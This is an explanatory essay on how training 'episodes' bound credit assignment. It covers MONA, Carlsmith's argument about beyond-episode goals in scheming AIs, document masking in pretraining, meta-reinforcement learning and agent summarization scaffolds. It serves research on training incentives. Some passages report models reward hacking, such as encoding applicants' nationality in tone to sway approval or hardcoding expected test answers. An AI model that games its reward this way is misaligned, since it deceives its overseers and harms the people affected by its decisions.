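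Cutting credit for later consequences has drawbacks. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing a program that just contains the expected test answers. A model trained with MONA would also struggle to find a brilliant plan that no overseer would approve in advance. And MONA removes an incentive to plan multi-step hacks, but doesn't guarantee that the model won't plan one for some other reason. The researchers don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but think it could become necessary for much more capable ones.

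To exclude later consequences from the update, a learning algorithm must also block their indirect effects. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based the approval of each rewritten application on a later decision by a frozen copy of the model. The model in training received credit for only one step, but it again learned to encode nationality in its tone, because the tone influenced the frozen copy's decision and, through the approval, the update.

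### The objection to "incentivized"

A comment on Carlsmith's post argues that we can know by definition which events cause an update, but not which concerns the update strengthens. It suggests the name "incentivizing episode" instead, for the stretch of events that does the incentivizing. Training on that stretch will probably make a model care about what happens in it, and possibly about other things too.

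The comment describes hypothetical designers who have excellent tools for reading a network and use them to reward any internal pattern that amounts to caring about what happens after some time t. Every event that affects the updates happens before t, but it would still be strange to say that, by definition, this training doesn't directly push the model to care about what comes after t. The comment adds that there can be pressure toward a longer-term goal even if good performance within the episode doesn't require one, as long as good performance makes such a goal more likely.

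Carlsmith had already conceded part of this. He describes a company that wants a model to maximize the company's long-term profit, so it immediately rewards actions that seem likely to do that. If the oversight is good enough, the model that earns the most reward might be one that aims at long-term profit. He agrees that it's natural to say training directly pressures the model toward that goal, but he still calls it a beyond-episode goal because he counts a consequence as part of the incentivized episode only if it actually happens and then affects an update.

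Forecasts don't count under this rule. Suppose a model acts at noon and gains coins at four o'clock. If an update at five responds to the coins, the incentivized episode extends to at least four o'clock. If a supervisor instead predicts at one o'clock that the model will gain the coins, and an update at two responds to that prediction, the coins fall outside the incentivized episode, even if the forecast is perfect and the update is identical. Carlsmith acknowledges that such forecasts could train a model to plan far ahead using fairly short episodes. MONA's approval is meant to do this on a small scale.

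The rule does identify a real boundary. Suppose the supervisor in the gold-coin example gives a bonus at minute ten if the model has started a mine that looks likely to produce gold for years. The boundary is still at minute ten in the sense that a flood in the mine at minute thirty can't change the update, which is already over. But the bonus rewards wanting gold over all time more than wanting coins only before minute ten, because only the first goal gives a model a reason to start the mine. The reward doesn't require the longer-term goal, since a model that simply wanted the bonus would also start the mine.

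The objection therefore succeeds against one inference in *Scheming AIs*, that beyond-episode goals are less likely to arise naturally because, by definition, training doesn't directly pressure a model to have them. The episode boundary still limits which real consequences can affect an update, but we can't use it to tell where a model's concerns will stop. Even according to the comment, the correction may not change Carlsmith's broader conclusions much.

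His rule also needs to require that the consequence change an update in a way that favors the choice that caused it. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating today raises tomorrow's reward by 1, which changes the size of tomorrow's update even under plain gradient learning. But that update credits tomorrow's choice, and the effect averages out, so the agent gets no push toward cooperating. A comment on another copy of Carlsmith's post proposes defining an episode as everything on a causal path from an action to a reward. That definition needs the same condition.

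Whether a learning algorithm rewards an action's later consequences depends on how the software assigns credit, whether it copies successful learners, whether it moves them between environments, and what an overseer has seen before giving approval. None of these is a property of the finished network. For example, the REINFORCE agent's entire policy is one number. A value that makes the agent defect almost always could come from plain gradient learning or from population-based training where selection was too weak to matter, even though the two methods create different incentives during training.

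A larger network can store more about its training, but it may not need to represent the episode boundary. In the original gold-coin example, a model whose goal is to collect coins over all time can earn the full reward without representing minute ten.

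## Pretraining on text without episodes

Before a language model receives any reward, it learns during pretraining to predict the next token of existing text. Pretraining usually involves far more text than the later stages, and it has no games to win or tasks to finish. By the time reinforcement learning introduces episodes, the network already has a great deal of internal structure that formed without them.

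### Predicting text that already exists

Developers start with a large collection of documents, such as web pages, scientific papers and code. They join the documents end to end, usually with an end-of-text token after each one, and cut the result into sequences of equal length. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a sequence length of 8,192 tokens for the first two stages of training.

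At every position in a sequence, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. If a document reads "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The software averages the loss over all positions before each update.

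Suppose the model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.6. The next input is still "mat", because that's what the document contains. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It lets the software calculate all 8,192 predictions at once, since no input depends on an earlier prediction.

A model's predictions therefore don't affect the text it reads afterwards. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on the same data in the same order, so the networks that predicted badly received the same tokens as those that predicted well. In chess, by contrast, a program that plays badly soon reaches different positions from one that plays well.

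A prediction can affect later losses only by changing a weight update, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't credit the prediction for that effect. In Krueger and colleagues' prediction test, a biased guess made the next number easier to predict, but a guess can't change the text of a fixed document. One model's text can end up in another's training data. For example, the Olmo 3 developers had an earlier Olmo model write exercises, which they inserted into long documents. But the earlier model had already finished training, so the exercises couldn't affect its own losses.

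### Looking for an episode in pretraining

Four units could plausibly count as the episode: the whole training run, a packed sequence (a fixed-length sequence that often contains several documents), a document, or a single token.

The whole run contains all the weight updates, and a prediction can affect a later loss only through them. Events after the run ends can't affect any update. But the run doesn't end with a score, and when it ends depends on the developers' schedule. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, trained on 5.93 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen largely to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, then 50 billion tokens in longer sequences. Each stage started with the previous stage's weights. For the larger model, the developers cut the first stage short at 5.5 trillion tokens.

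A packed sequence has the cleanest reset because the model starts each one without activations from the last, and no gradient passes between them. But the cut can fall in the middle of a sentence. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026), sequences of 8,192 tokens split *Moby-Dick* into 35 fragments. The weights also don't update at the end of each sequence. The smaller Olmo 3 model learned from about 4 million tokens per update, or roughly 500 sequences.

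A document is the most intuitive unit because it has a beginning, an end and usually one subject. But a long document can span many sequences and contain its own boundaries, such as chapter breaks. Freeburg deleted the chapter headings from twelve books and found that five models, with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters, were slightly worse at predicting the prose that followed. Removing the headings' Markdown formatting but keeping their words made no measurable difference. So these models use chapter headings as cues, but a single book has many chapters.

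Whether the end of a document is also a boundary in the model's computation depends on a setting called the attention mask.

### Three documents in one sequence

Most current language models are transformers. At every layer, a transformer computes two lists of numbers for each position, a key and a value, which later positions use to look up information from earlier in the text. This look-up is called attention, and the mask determines which positions it can use. Ordinary causal masking allows every earlier position in the sequence, while intra-document masking allows only those in the same document.

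Suppose documents of 3,000, 500 and 4,692 tokens, including their end-of-text tokens, fill a sequence of 8,192. The number of unrelated tokens that each document's first token can attend to depends on the mask:

| Document | Positions | Causal masking | Intra-document masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 3,001 to 3,500 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Third | 3,501 to 8,192 | 3,500 | 0 |

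Causal masking allows 33,558,528 pairs of positions in this sequence, counting each position's attention to itself. Of these, 3,000 × 500 + 3,500 × 4,692 = 17,922,000, or 53%, join positions in different documents.

To apply the intra-document mask, the software adds −∞ to the attention score of each forbidden pair of positions, which makes its attention weight 0. *Regret Pre-training* (2026) defines the rule with a function φ that gives the document number of each position. Attention between positions i and j is forbidden if φ(i) ≠ φ(j). In this example, φ(3,500) is 2 and φ(3,501) is 3. Like the end-of-episode flag, φ belongs to the training software. The network doesn't have to detect where the third document starts, because the software already blocks attention to everything before it.

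One prediction still crosses the boundary. The second document ends at position 3,500, so the next token is the first of the third document, and nothing in the second document helps to predict it. Monea and colleagues leave such positions out of the loss.

Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) compared causal masking, then the standard choice, with intra-document masking in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens. With sequences of 8,192 tokens and randomly packed documents, intra-document masking reduced average perplexity on new documents from 9.07 to 8.08, but made training about 4% less efficient. Perplexity is another way to express the loss. A value of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

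Zhao and colleagues also tested whether models trained with causal masking learn to ignore text from before an end-of-text token. They joined pairs of unrelated documents and measured attention as the models processed the second one. Even 256 tokens into the second document, 45–52% of the models' attention still went to the first, so they hadn't learned to cut off attention at the end-of-text token. A position can receive a lot of attention and contribute little, however, so these figures don't measure how much useful information came from the first document.

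A hard boundary between documents isn't always best. Packing similar documents together and keeping causal masking lowered perplexity to 8.29. On reading tasks, these models averaged 34.5%, slightly above the 33.2% for models trained with intra-document masking.

Developers have continued to make different choices. *KORMo* (2025), the report on a Korean reasoning model, says that intra-document masking averaged 44.48% on benchmarks and causal masking 43.38%, so the developers adopted intra-document masking. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) also keeps attention within documents when training a 100-billion-parameter model to reconstruct corrupted text. But the *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) allows attention between documents in different languages so that the model can learn how the languages correspond.

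The Olmo 3 developers used intra-document masking when they extended the context window to 65,536 tokens, but Freeburg found no such setting in their scripts for the earlier stages. Freeburg also reports that DeepSeek-V3's developers packed documents without masking between them, and that Llama 3's developers found masking had "limited impact" in standard pretraining but was important for very long sequences.

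The mask can also change how quickly a model learns. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), models needed more documents to converge when the documents were packed together. Disabling attention between documents largely removed the difference.

Two models could therefore be trained on the same documents in the same order, one with hard boundaries between documents and the other without. The second benefits more from learning to recognize where a document ends, because it has to infer which earlier text is irrelevant.

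### How later tokens shape earlier computation

Each token has its own prediction and loss, and the next input doesn't depend on what the model predicted. In a transformer, the computation at one position also produces keys and values that later predictions use, so the loss at a later position sends gradients back into the earlier computation. Tokens are therefore not separate one-step tasks, as they would be if each loss trained only the computation at its own position.

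Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and let ∇ᵢℓⱼ be its gradient, counting only how the network used its weights at position i. In a sequence of n predictions, the computation at position i contributes

∇ᵢℓᵢ + ∇ᵢℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ∇ᵢℓₙ

to the total gradient. The first term trains the network to predict the next token. The others train it to leave useful information for later positions. In the example with three documents, causal masking lets the loss at the end of the third document affect the computation at the start of the first. Intra-document masking blocks this, so it limits credit as well as information.

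Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much those later terms matter. They distinguish two reasons a network's activations might help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something to help with a later prediction, even though it is irrelevant to the current one. With breadcrumbs, what the network computes for the current prediction happens to help with later ones too.

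To separate the two, they trained networks with only the first term, ∇ᵢℓᵢ, which they call myopic training. The network can still read what earlier positions have stored, but losses at later positions don't train it to store anything. If the loss ends up much higher than with normal training, pre-caching must have been important.

They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. At each position n, a small two-layer network receives a random number xₙ and a switch. The network has to output xₙ if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers if it is on. The efficient method is to calculate and store sin(10xₙ) as soon as xₙ arrives, even though the answer at position n never requires it.

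Networks with normal training did pre-cache. A linear probe could read sin(10xₙ) from the activations after the first layer, and it couldn't have calculated the sine from xₙ itself. When the switch was on 30% of the time, the normal network's scaled loss was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, while a network that always output zero would score 1.26. Pre-caching appeared even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which meant about 90% of the stored values were never needed.

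Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens:

| Training method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier text reduced the normal model's loss by 2.05, and myopic training reduced that benefit by only 0.12, or about 6%. Breadcrumbs could therefore account for most of the benefit. The myopic model did better than the normal model at the start of a sequence, where the normal model had little stored information to use.

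The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 comparison, because the Pythia models had already gone through normal pretraining before they were trained further with each method. The sequences were again only 64 tokens long, so the experiment couldn't detect preparation for anything further ahead.

The gap doesn't depend on size alone. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on simple children's stories and got a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with normal training. Parts of speech and other grammatical features were about as easy to read from the myopic models as from the normal ones. Pre-caching played a larger role for one feature, a token's position in the original story, although the models received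 only 64-token excerpts. This feature is a partial counterpart to a clock, but it measures progress through a story rather than through a training sequence.

Rofin and colleagues identify another way for a network to learn features that don't help it predict the next token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation it learns because it's useful at one position can also run at positions where it isn't. They call this circuit sharing. Circuit sharing helped to explain why a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represented squares that had no bearing on the next move, though less accurately than squares that did. So if a probe finds information about the distant future at some position, that doesn't prove that training rewarded the network for storing it there.

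They then studied Gemma 2, a larger model that Google had already trained. The features that most influenced later predictions, relative to their influence on the next one, were less useful for decoding upcoming tokens up to five positions ahead. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation of why researchers can often decode upcoming tokens from a model's activations. However, the method examines only the finished model, so it can't show how those features arose.

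The two jobs seem to compete for space. Monea and colleagues gave a transformer a separate step for each prediction and discarded most of its results, so that later positions relied on the other stream of computation. At 1.7 billion parameters, this reduced the loss from 2.458 to 2.390. A control with the same extra computation but no separation reached 2.410, so separation accounts for about 0.02 of the improvement.

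### Preparing for later text and changing it

Wu and colleagues describe larger models as "planning for the future", but the preparation they measured takes place entirely within the network's activations. It can improve a later prediction without changing any later event. Similarly, someone reading a detective story might note a suspicious glove in chapter two, which helps them guess the murderer but doesn't change who did it.

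Suppose the next token in some passage is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the text after A is harder to predict, so the rest of the passage adds a loss of 3 after A and 1 after B. If the model gives A and B their true probabilities, its average loss on this token is 0.67. If it gives B a probability of 0.9 and A 0.1, the loss on this token rises to 1.42. The average loss on the rest is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 in both cases, because the document already determines which token comes next. Favoring B therefore raises the total loss from 2.87 to 3.62.

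Suppose the software continued the text from the model's own choice but still scored the first prediction against the original document. Favoring B would reduce the later loss to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, and the total would fall from 2.87 to 2.62. Training that adjusted the first prediction to reduce this total would push the model to steer toward text that is easy to predict. Pretraining on fixed documents doesn't create this incentive, although it does reward the network for storing information that helps it predict the text after A.

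The word "myopic" can obscure this distinction because Wu and colleagues apply it to what a network computes, while Hubinger applies it to the outcomes a model acts to bring about. A network could store information for use 8,000 tokens later and still be myopic in Hubinger's sense, since it might have no preference about what those tokens are.

The missing incentive also doesn't rule out such a preference in a pretrained network, just as the ten-minute limit didn't rule out the all-time goal in the gold-coin example.

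### What a network brings into reinforcement learning

The Olmo 3 reasoning models went through two further stages before reinforcement learning. The first was supervised fine-tuning, where the models learned to predict the tokens of example responses, again with teacher forcing. The second trained them to favor the better of two existing responses. The models wrote their own responses during training, and received rewards for them, only in reinforcement learning. Each token a model chose became part of its input, so its outputs could affect both what it read next and how much reward it got.

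By then, the network had learned from text that looks like an episode, because the second stage of pretraining included instructions with answers and worked examples of reasoning. In a comparison on an intermediate version of the training data, adding this material raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7. A network can therefore learn what usually follows a question, and what a finished answer looks like, before any reward depends on finishing an answer.

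The developers did not add the special tokens that mark chat turns until supervised fine-tuning. When they tried adding them earlier, the model produced the tokens in its answers, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 49% to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer read the answers. When the same markers were written as ordinary text, the score was 46%. Explicit conversation boundaries are therefore added late, to a network that already has other ways to recognize where a piece of text ends.

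A pretrained network may have trained on few sequences as long as those reinforcement learning requires. Freeburg calculates that over 95% of pretraining tokens in four model families came in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, about 17 billion of roughly 6.1 trillion tokens, or 0.3%, came from the long documents in the final stage. A response in reinforcement learning can run past 16,000 tokens, all of which may share one reward.

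The time spans that people write about aren't limited to an episode. Letters, contracts and histories describe people who act for the sake of results years away, and representing those aims can help a network predict such text. Reinforcement learning can then draw on these representations. For example, the episode in a coding task may end when the tests run, but in the pretraining text, passing the tests often comes before a code review, a release and complaints from users. If representing those later events doesn't reduce the reward, training is unlikely to remove the representations.

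## Models that carry information across many tasks in one context

When a chess game ends, the training software clears the network's memory. Some training methods keep it, because the next episode is another attempt at the same task and information from the first attempt will help in the second. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning. Training adjusts the weights so that the network becomes good at learning new tasks without further changes to the weights.

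### A second attempt at the same maze

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which passes a list of activations called the hidden state from each step to the next. In one of their tasks, the agent searches a randomly generated maze for a target, then starts again in the same maze with the target in the same place. The researchers call each attempt an episode and the series of attempts at one maze a trial. The hidden state carries over from episode to episode, and the software clears it only when a new maze begins.

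Training maximizes the total reward over the trial. Suppose a trial has two episodes, and the agent needs 30 steps to find the target by searching but only 10 if it already knows the way. Searching gives a reward of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and going straight there gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. An agent that remembers the first episode gets 0.4 in total, while one that forgets it and searches again gets −0.4.

The weights stay fixed during a trial, so everything the agent learns about a particular maze is in the hidden state. This can work very well. Duan and colleagues also tested RL² on rows of slot machines with unknown payout rates. With ten machines and 100 pulls, it earned 83.5 on average, compared with 49.9 for random pulls and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method mathematicians designed for this problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7.

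In ordinary reinforcement learning, the end-of-episode flag can be used to compute the loss without being given to the network. In RL², the network receives the flag as an input at every step, along with the new state, its last action and the reward. It therefore has an exact signal for the end of each episode, but training rewards it for retaining information from one episode to the next. Duan and colleagues also tried networks that automatically reset part of the hidden state after each episode, and found no improvement.

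A probe could probably find the flag in this network's activations, but the flag marks when the simulator puts the agent back at the start. It doesn't mark the end of the trial, when later rewards stop counting.

Weight updates don't line up with episodes either. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RL² as updating the weights once every K episodes on a task. On that description, a goal that covers all K episodes would extend past the end of an episode but not past a weight update, so it wouldn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' first condition for deceptive alignment.

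### The same structure with the names swapped

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) appeared in the same month as *RL²* and described almost the same method, but swapped the meanings of "episode" and "trial". An episode is the whole series of attempts at one task, and a trial is one of those attempts. The software clears the hidden state at the start of each episode. DeepMind used Wang and colleagues' terms for its Adaptive Agent, which learns new tasks in a simulated 3D world. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes trials of 10 to 40 seconds, with one to six trials in each episode. According to a footnote, this reverses Duan and colleagues' terms so that "trial" matches its use in research on human behavior.

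| Work | One attempt (memory stays afterwards) | All attempts at one task (memory cleared afterwards) |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Episode | Trial |
| Wang and colleagues | Trial | Episode |
| Adaptive Agent | Trial | Episode |

In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) call one attempt an "episode" and a series of attempts a "trial" or "lifetime". They also show that one can rewrite the whole problem as a single task with a hidden part, such as which maze or slot machine the agent is facing. One episode of the rewritten task is an entire trial, which contains many episodes in the original sense. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses "episode" for something smaller, a stretch of reasoning inside a single response by the language model R1. A new episode starts wherever a step opens with a phrase such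 as "Wait" or "Alternatively".

These setups also give the network different signals. Duan and colleagues' network receives a flag after each attempt. Wang and colleagues' network receives no such flag, but in the slot-machine tasks it receives the number of the current pull. One of these tasks always lasts 100 pulls, so the pull number indicates how many remain before the task changes. The Adaptive Agent receives information about both the trial and the time. A researcher looking for "the end of the episode" would look for the end of an attempt in one network and the end of a task in another, even if both had trained in the same way.

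Rewards can also start counting only after the first few attempts, as in the setups with free exploration that Beck and colleagues describe. The simulator may behave identically before and after this change, so the agent may not observe any sign of it.

### Language models trained over several attempts

Researchers have since applied the same structure to language models. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, up to three attempts at each task. For an action in the first attempt, the return is

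G = g₁ + 0.6g₂ + 0.36g₃

where g₁ is the reward still to come in that attempt, and g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the next two. The end of an attempt is therefore a partial boundary for credit, like the discount of 0.1 in White's taxi experiment.

In Minesweeper, the strongest model with ordinary training succeeded 52.0% of the time on its first attempt and 55.1% within three attempts. The model that Jiang and colleagues trained across attempts succeeded 44.1% of the time on its first attempt but 74.4% within three. The pattern was the same in an online shopping task. These results are consistent with the model using its first attempt partly to gather information, although it might also do worse on first attempts because training put less pressure on them.

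Between attempts, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong. The reward from the next attempt trains it to write better reflections. Each reflection comes after one episode ends and before the next begins, so a boundary around either episode would leave it out.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, removed even the partial boundary. Their model plays three episodes of a game. The game resets each time, but the full transcript stays in the context window. The reward is the number of episodes the model wins, and all three episodes share one advantage, equal to that reward minus the group's average.

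Suppose a group has two transcripts. In one, the model loses the first episode and wins the next two, while in the other it wins the first and loses the next two. The rewards are 2 and 1, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Training makes the moves in the losing first episode more likely and those in the winning first episode less likely. After training on games such as Wordle and Blackjack, a 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on two games it had never trained on.

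### What passes from one attempt to the next

A hidden state that survives the end of an episode could contain anything from a full record of events to a single useful fact. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that it acts as a belief state, a probability for each task the agent might be facing. They formally treat the end of an episode as an ordinary event in the task, in which the environment returns the agent to the start. Only the last such event ends the trial.

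To test the idea, they trained a second agent, RL¹. Its hidden state reset after every episode, but from the second episode on, its observations included the identity of the task. If RL¹ did as well as RL², the task's identity was all that RL² needed to carry from one episode to the next.

The first environment has two levers. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other gives nothing. Each pull is an episode, and a trial has ten episodes. The first pull is a guess, so its average reward is 0.5. Its result shows which lever gives the reward, so an agent can get 1 from each of the other nine pulls. The highest possible average total is therefore 9.5, which both agents reached. An agent that lost its memory after each pull and got no help would average 5.

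The second environment is a corridor with a goal at the left or right end, and each trial has two episodes. Both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and went straight to it in the second, taking 15.5 steps on average.

For the levers, the belief state starts at 0.5 for each task, moves to 1 for one task and 0 for the other after the first pull, and stays there through the next nine episodes. It returns to 0.5 only because the software clears the hidden state at the end of the trial. Alver and Precup think this account also explains some of RL²'s known failures. When rewards are rare, for instance, the agent gets too little evidence to work out which task it is facing.

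The experiments show that the task's identity is enough to produce the behavior, but they don't rule out that RL² stores other information. With only two possible tasks, there is also little else worth storing. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. They trained one function to translate the network's states into ideal belief states and another to translate them back, then checked whether the translated states changed and led to actions in the same way as the originals. A network that kept "win, then loss" separate from "loss, then win" could fail this test, because both histories justify the same belief about a slot machine with a fixed payout rate.

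Kuo and colleagues found that RL² agents could act almost optimally even when their internal states matched the ideal belief states poorly. The match improved when the researchers trained part of the network to predict upcoming observations and rewards. So a probe that reads the current task from a hidden state can't show that the network has discarded the details of earlier episodes.

### Task changes that nobody announces

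In the setups described so far, the software clears the network's memory when the task changes, so the network doesn't have to detect the change. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, did not clear the memory at task changes. Their networks predict sequences of 256 zeros and ones. The probability of a one stays constant for a while, then jumps to a new value without any signal.

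For comparison, they used a predictor that is given the locations of the jumps. It counts the 1s since the last jump and predicts a 1 with probability (number of 1s + ½)/(n + 1), where n is the number of digits since that jump. After 18 1s in 20 digits, its prediction is 0.88. At the next jump it truly resets, with both counts returning to zero and the prediction to 0.5.

When every stretch had the same length, the networks learned exactly when the jumps would come and did as well as this predictor. They behaved as though they had a clean internal boundary, much as an agent can learn a time limit that never varies. When the jumps came at random, several types of network, including transformers, came close to the best possible predictor, which weights many possible divisions of the sequence by how well each fits the digits so far, rather than choosing one. Genewein and colleagues compared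 predictions and didn't look inside the networks, so their results are evidence about behavior.

A small calculation shows what such a prediction involves. Suppose someone reading a text expects the task to change at each new line with probability 0.1. The next line is four times as likely under a new task as under the old one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the task has changed is

(0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.31

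This number would be 1 after a reset and 0 for a reader who saw no boundary. At 0.31, the best prediction for the next line is still based mostly on the old task.

If the second line also favors a new task by four to one, the probability rises to 0.71, and after a third such line it is 0.92. Each step allows for another 0.1 chance of a change. If the second line instead favors the old task by four to one, the probability falls to 0.13. A very strong cue works almost like a reset. For example, a heading that is 1,000 times as likely at a change of task would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.99 in a single line.

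Even after three lines of evidence, the reader doesn't know where the change happened. The probability is 72% for the first line, 16% for the second and 4% for the third, with 8% left for no change. A network that tracked these probabilities perfectly would not treat any single position as the boundary.

### How language models represent a change of task

A language model can learn a task from examples in its context window without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. One context may contain examples of a translation task, a question about something else and a document on a third subject. The model can usually still attend to the earlier text, so it has to infer which parts still apply.

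Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found a mechanism in small transformers that could represent a partial belief. It relies on task vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to particular tasks. When the networks had to infer which of their training tasks they were given, they took a weighted average of these vectors, with weights that followed Bayes' rule. A network that worked this way could represent the reader's state after one line as 0.69 of the old task's vector plus 0.31 of the new one's. For tasks absent from training, the networks used a separate set of directions, almost at right angles to these.

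Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested what happens in full-sized language models when a rule changes without warning. The model sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "zir", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $5 or $25 and a wrong one earns nothing. From time to time, the correct answers for all four words flip. A model that has learned this structure can flip its answers to the other three words after a single mistake.

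Zeng and Wang separated the sessions in which models did this from those in which they didn't. In the successful sessions, accuracy fell to almost 0% on the first question after a flip, since nothing had yet signaled the change, and rose to about 80% on the next. Humans recovered to over 90%. The 80% is partly a result of selection, because Zeng and Wang counted a session as successful only if accuracy on that second question was above chance. The share of successful sessions is more informative: 16.2% for the original models and 76.1% after further training on sequences from the same kind of task.

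They also trained decoders to read from the activations which of the two rules was in force. Before the next word appeared, the decoders were right about 90% of the time in unsuccessful sessions and 93% in successful ones, so the activations usually contained this information even when the models failed to use it. The difference was larger once the word was present, when a decoder trained on one pair of words and tested on another scored 75% in unsuccessful sessions and 85% in successful ones. The successful models therefore represented the rule in a form that depended less on the particular word. When Zeng and Wang trained models directly to have this more uniform representation, the share of successful sessions rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, which suggests that the representation helps cause the behavior.

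These decoders read the current rule, so a boundary between rules appears only as a change in their output. That change can't come before the model sees its first evidence of the new rule, so it comes at least one answer after the actual boundary.

The old task can also keep interfering after the change. *When Context Sticks* (2026) gave small transformers misleading examples from one task, followed by correct examples of another. Even a few misleading examples made their predictions significantly worse. A model that reset cleanly at the change would not have been affected.

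Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that a single model can contain two kinds of task representation that appear at different times. They gave Google's Gemma 3 models prompts made of questions and answers, such as words and their opposites. At almost every token after the first example, a simple decoder could identify the task. They also copied the activations at one token into a prompt with no examples to test whether the model would perform the task. For most tasks, this worked only when the activations came from the colon just before an answer.

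When each answer had several parts that called for different tasks, the activations copied from the colon usually produced only the first part. Representations of the later parts formed at the commas before them. The method copies one token and one layer at a time, so it could miss a representation that is spread more widely. Still, the results show that different tests can give different boundaries. In the copying test, a task representation appears just before an answer and can fade before the next part, while the decoder detects the same task throughout the prompt.

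## Summaries, memory files and agent scaffolds

A context window can hold several tasks, but some tasks are too long to fit in one window. A coding agent that reads files, runs tests and revises its work may use hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task. To get past the limit, developers rely on a scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its tools, calls it repeatedly and controls what goes into its context.

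### Restarting on a summary

*Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how Composer, the model behind the coding tool Cursor, summarizes its own context. When the context reaches a set length, the scaffold inserts a request for a summary. The model writes one, and the scaffold replaces the old context with the summary and details such as the current plan, the remaining tasks and the number of summaries so far. The model then continues from there.

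In one test, Composer worked for 170 turns to get the video game Doom running on a simulated processor. It condensed more than 100,000 tokens into a summary of about 1,000. One heading in the summary introduces the work left "for the next assistant", although that assistant was the same model with the same weights.

While a transformer writes, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. An ordinary restart discards these, and the model computes new ones from the summary. It loses anything it had worked out but not written down. The restart resets the activations as completely as starting a new chess game would, but it doesn't reset the outside world, so any files the agent edited stay as it left them.

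### One reward for several segments

In *ReSum*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained web-search agents with such restarts. If a rollout (one attempt at a task) contains K summaries, the software cuts it into K + 1 segments, and Wu and colleagues call each segment a training episode. Only the last segment contains an answer, which another language model marks as right or wrong. The software converts this reward into a group-relative advantage and assigns it to every segment of the rollout.

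Suppose a model summarizes its work and restarts twice during a search, then answers correctly and receives an advantage of +1. The first of the three "episodes" stops mid-search, with no answer or reward of its own. Its tokens still get +1 because the model answered correctly two restarts later. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode covers all three segments.

Wu and colleagues tested agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters on three sets of difficult questions. Restarting from summaries raised the success rate by an average of 4.5 percentage points without training. The abstract reports a further gain of 8.2 points from training, but the gain calculated from the individual models' success rates is 4.4 points. The largest agent improved from 24.1% to 33.3% on questions in Chinese. An agent that trained in a single window and used summaries only at test time reached 29.3%, so some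 of the gain seems to come from training across restarts.

In ReSum, a separate model writes the summaries, and the final reward doesn't train it. Lu, Sun and colleagues, in *Beyond the Context Window*, train one network to do the task and write the summaries. Their derivation shows why this needs little new machinery. Leaving aside the environment's responses, which don't depend on the weights, the probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the model's actions. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the policy gradient is

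∇J = E[R × (∇ log π(a₁ | c₁) + ∇ log π(a₂ | c₂) + … + ∇ log π(a_T | c_T))]

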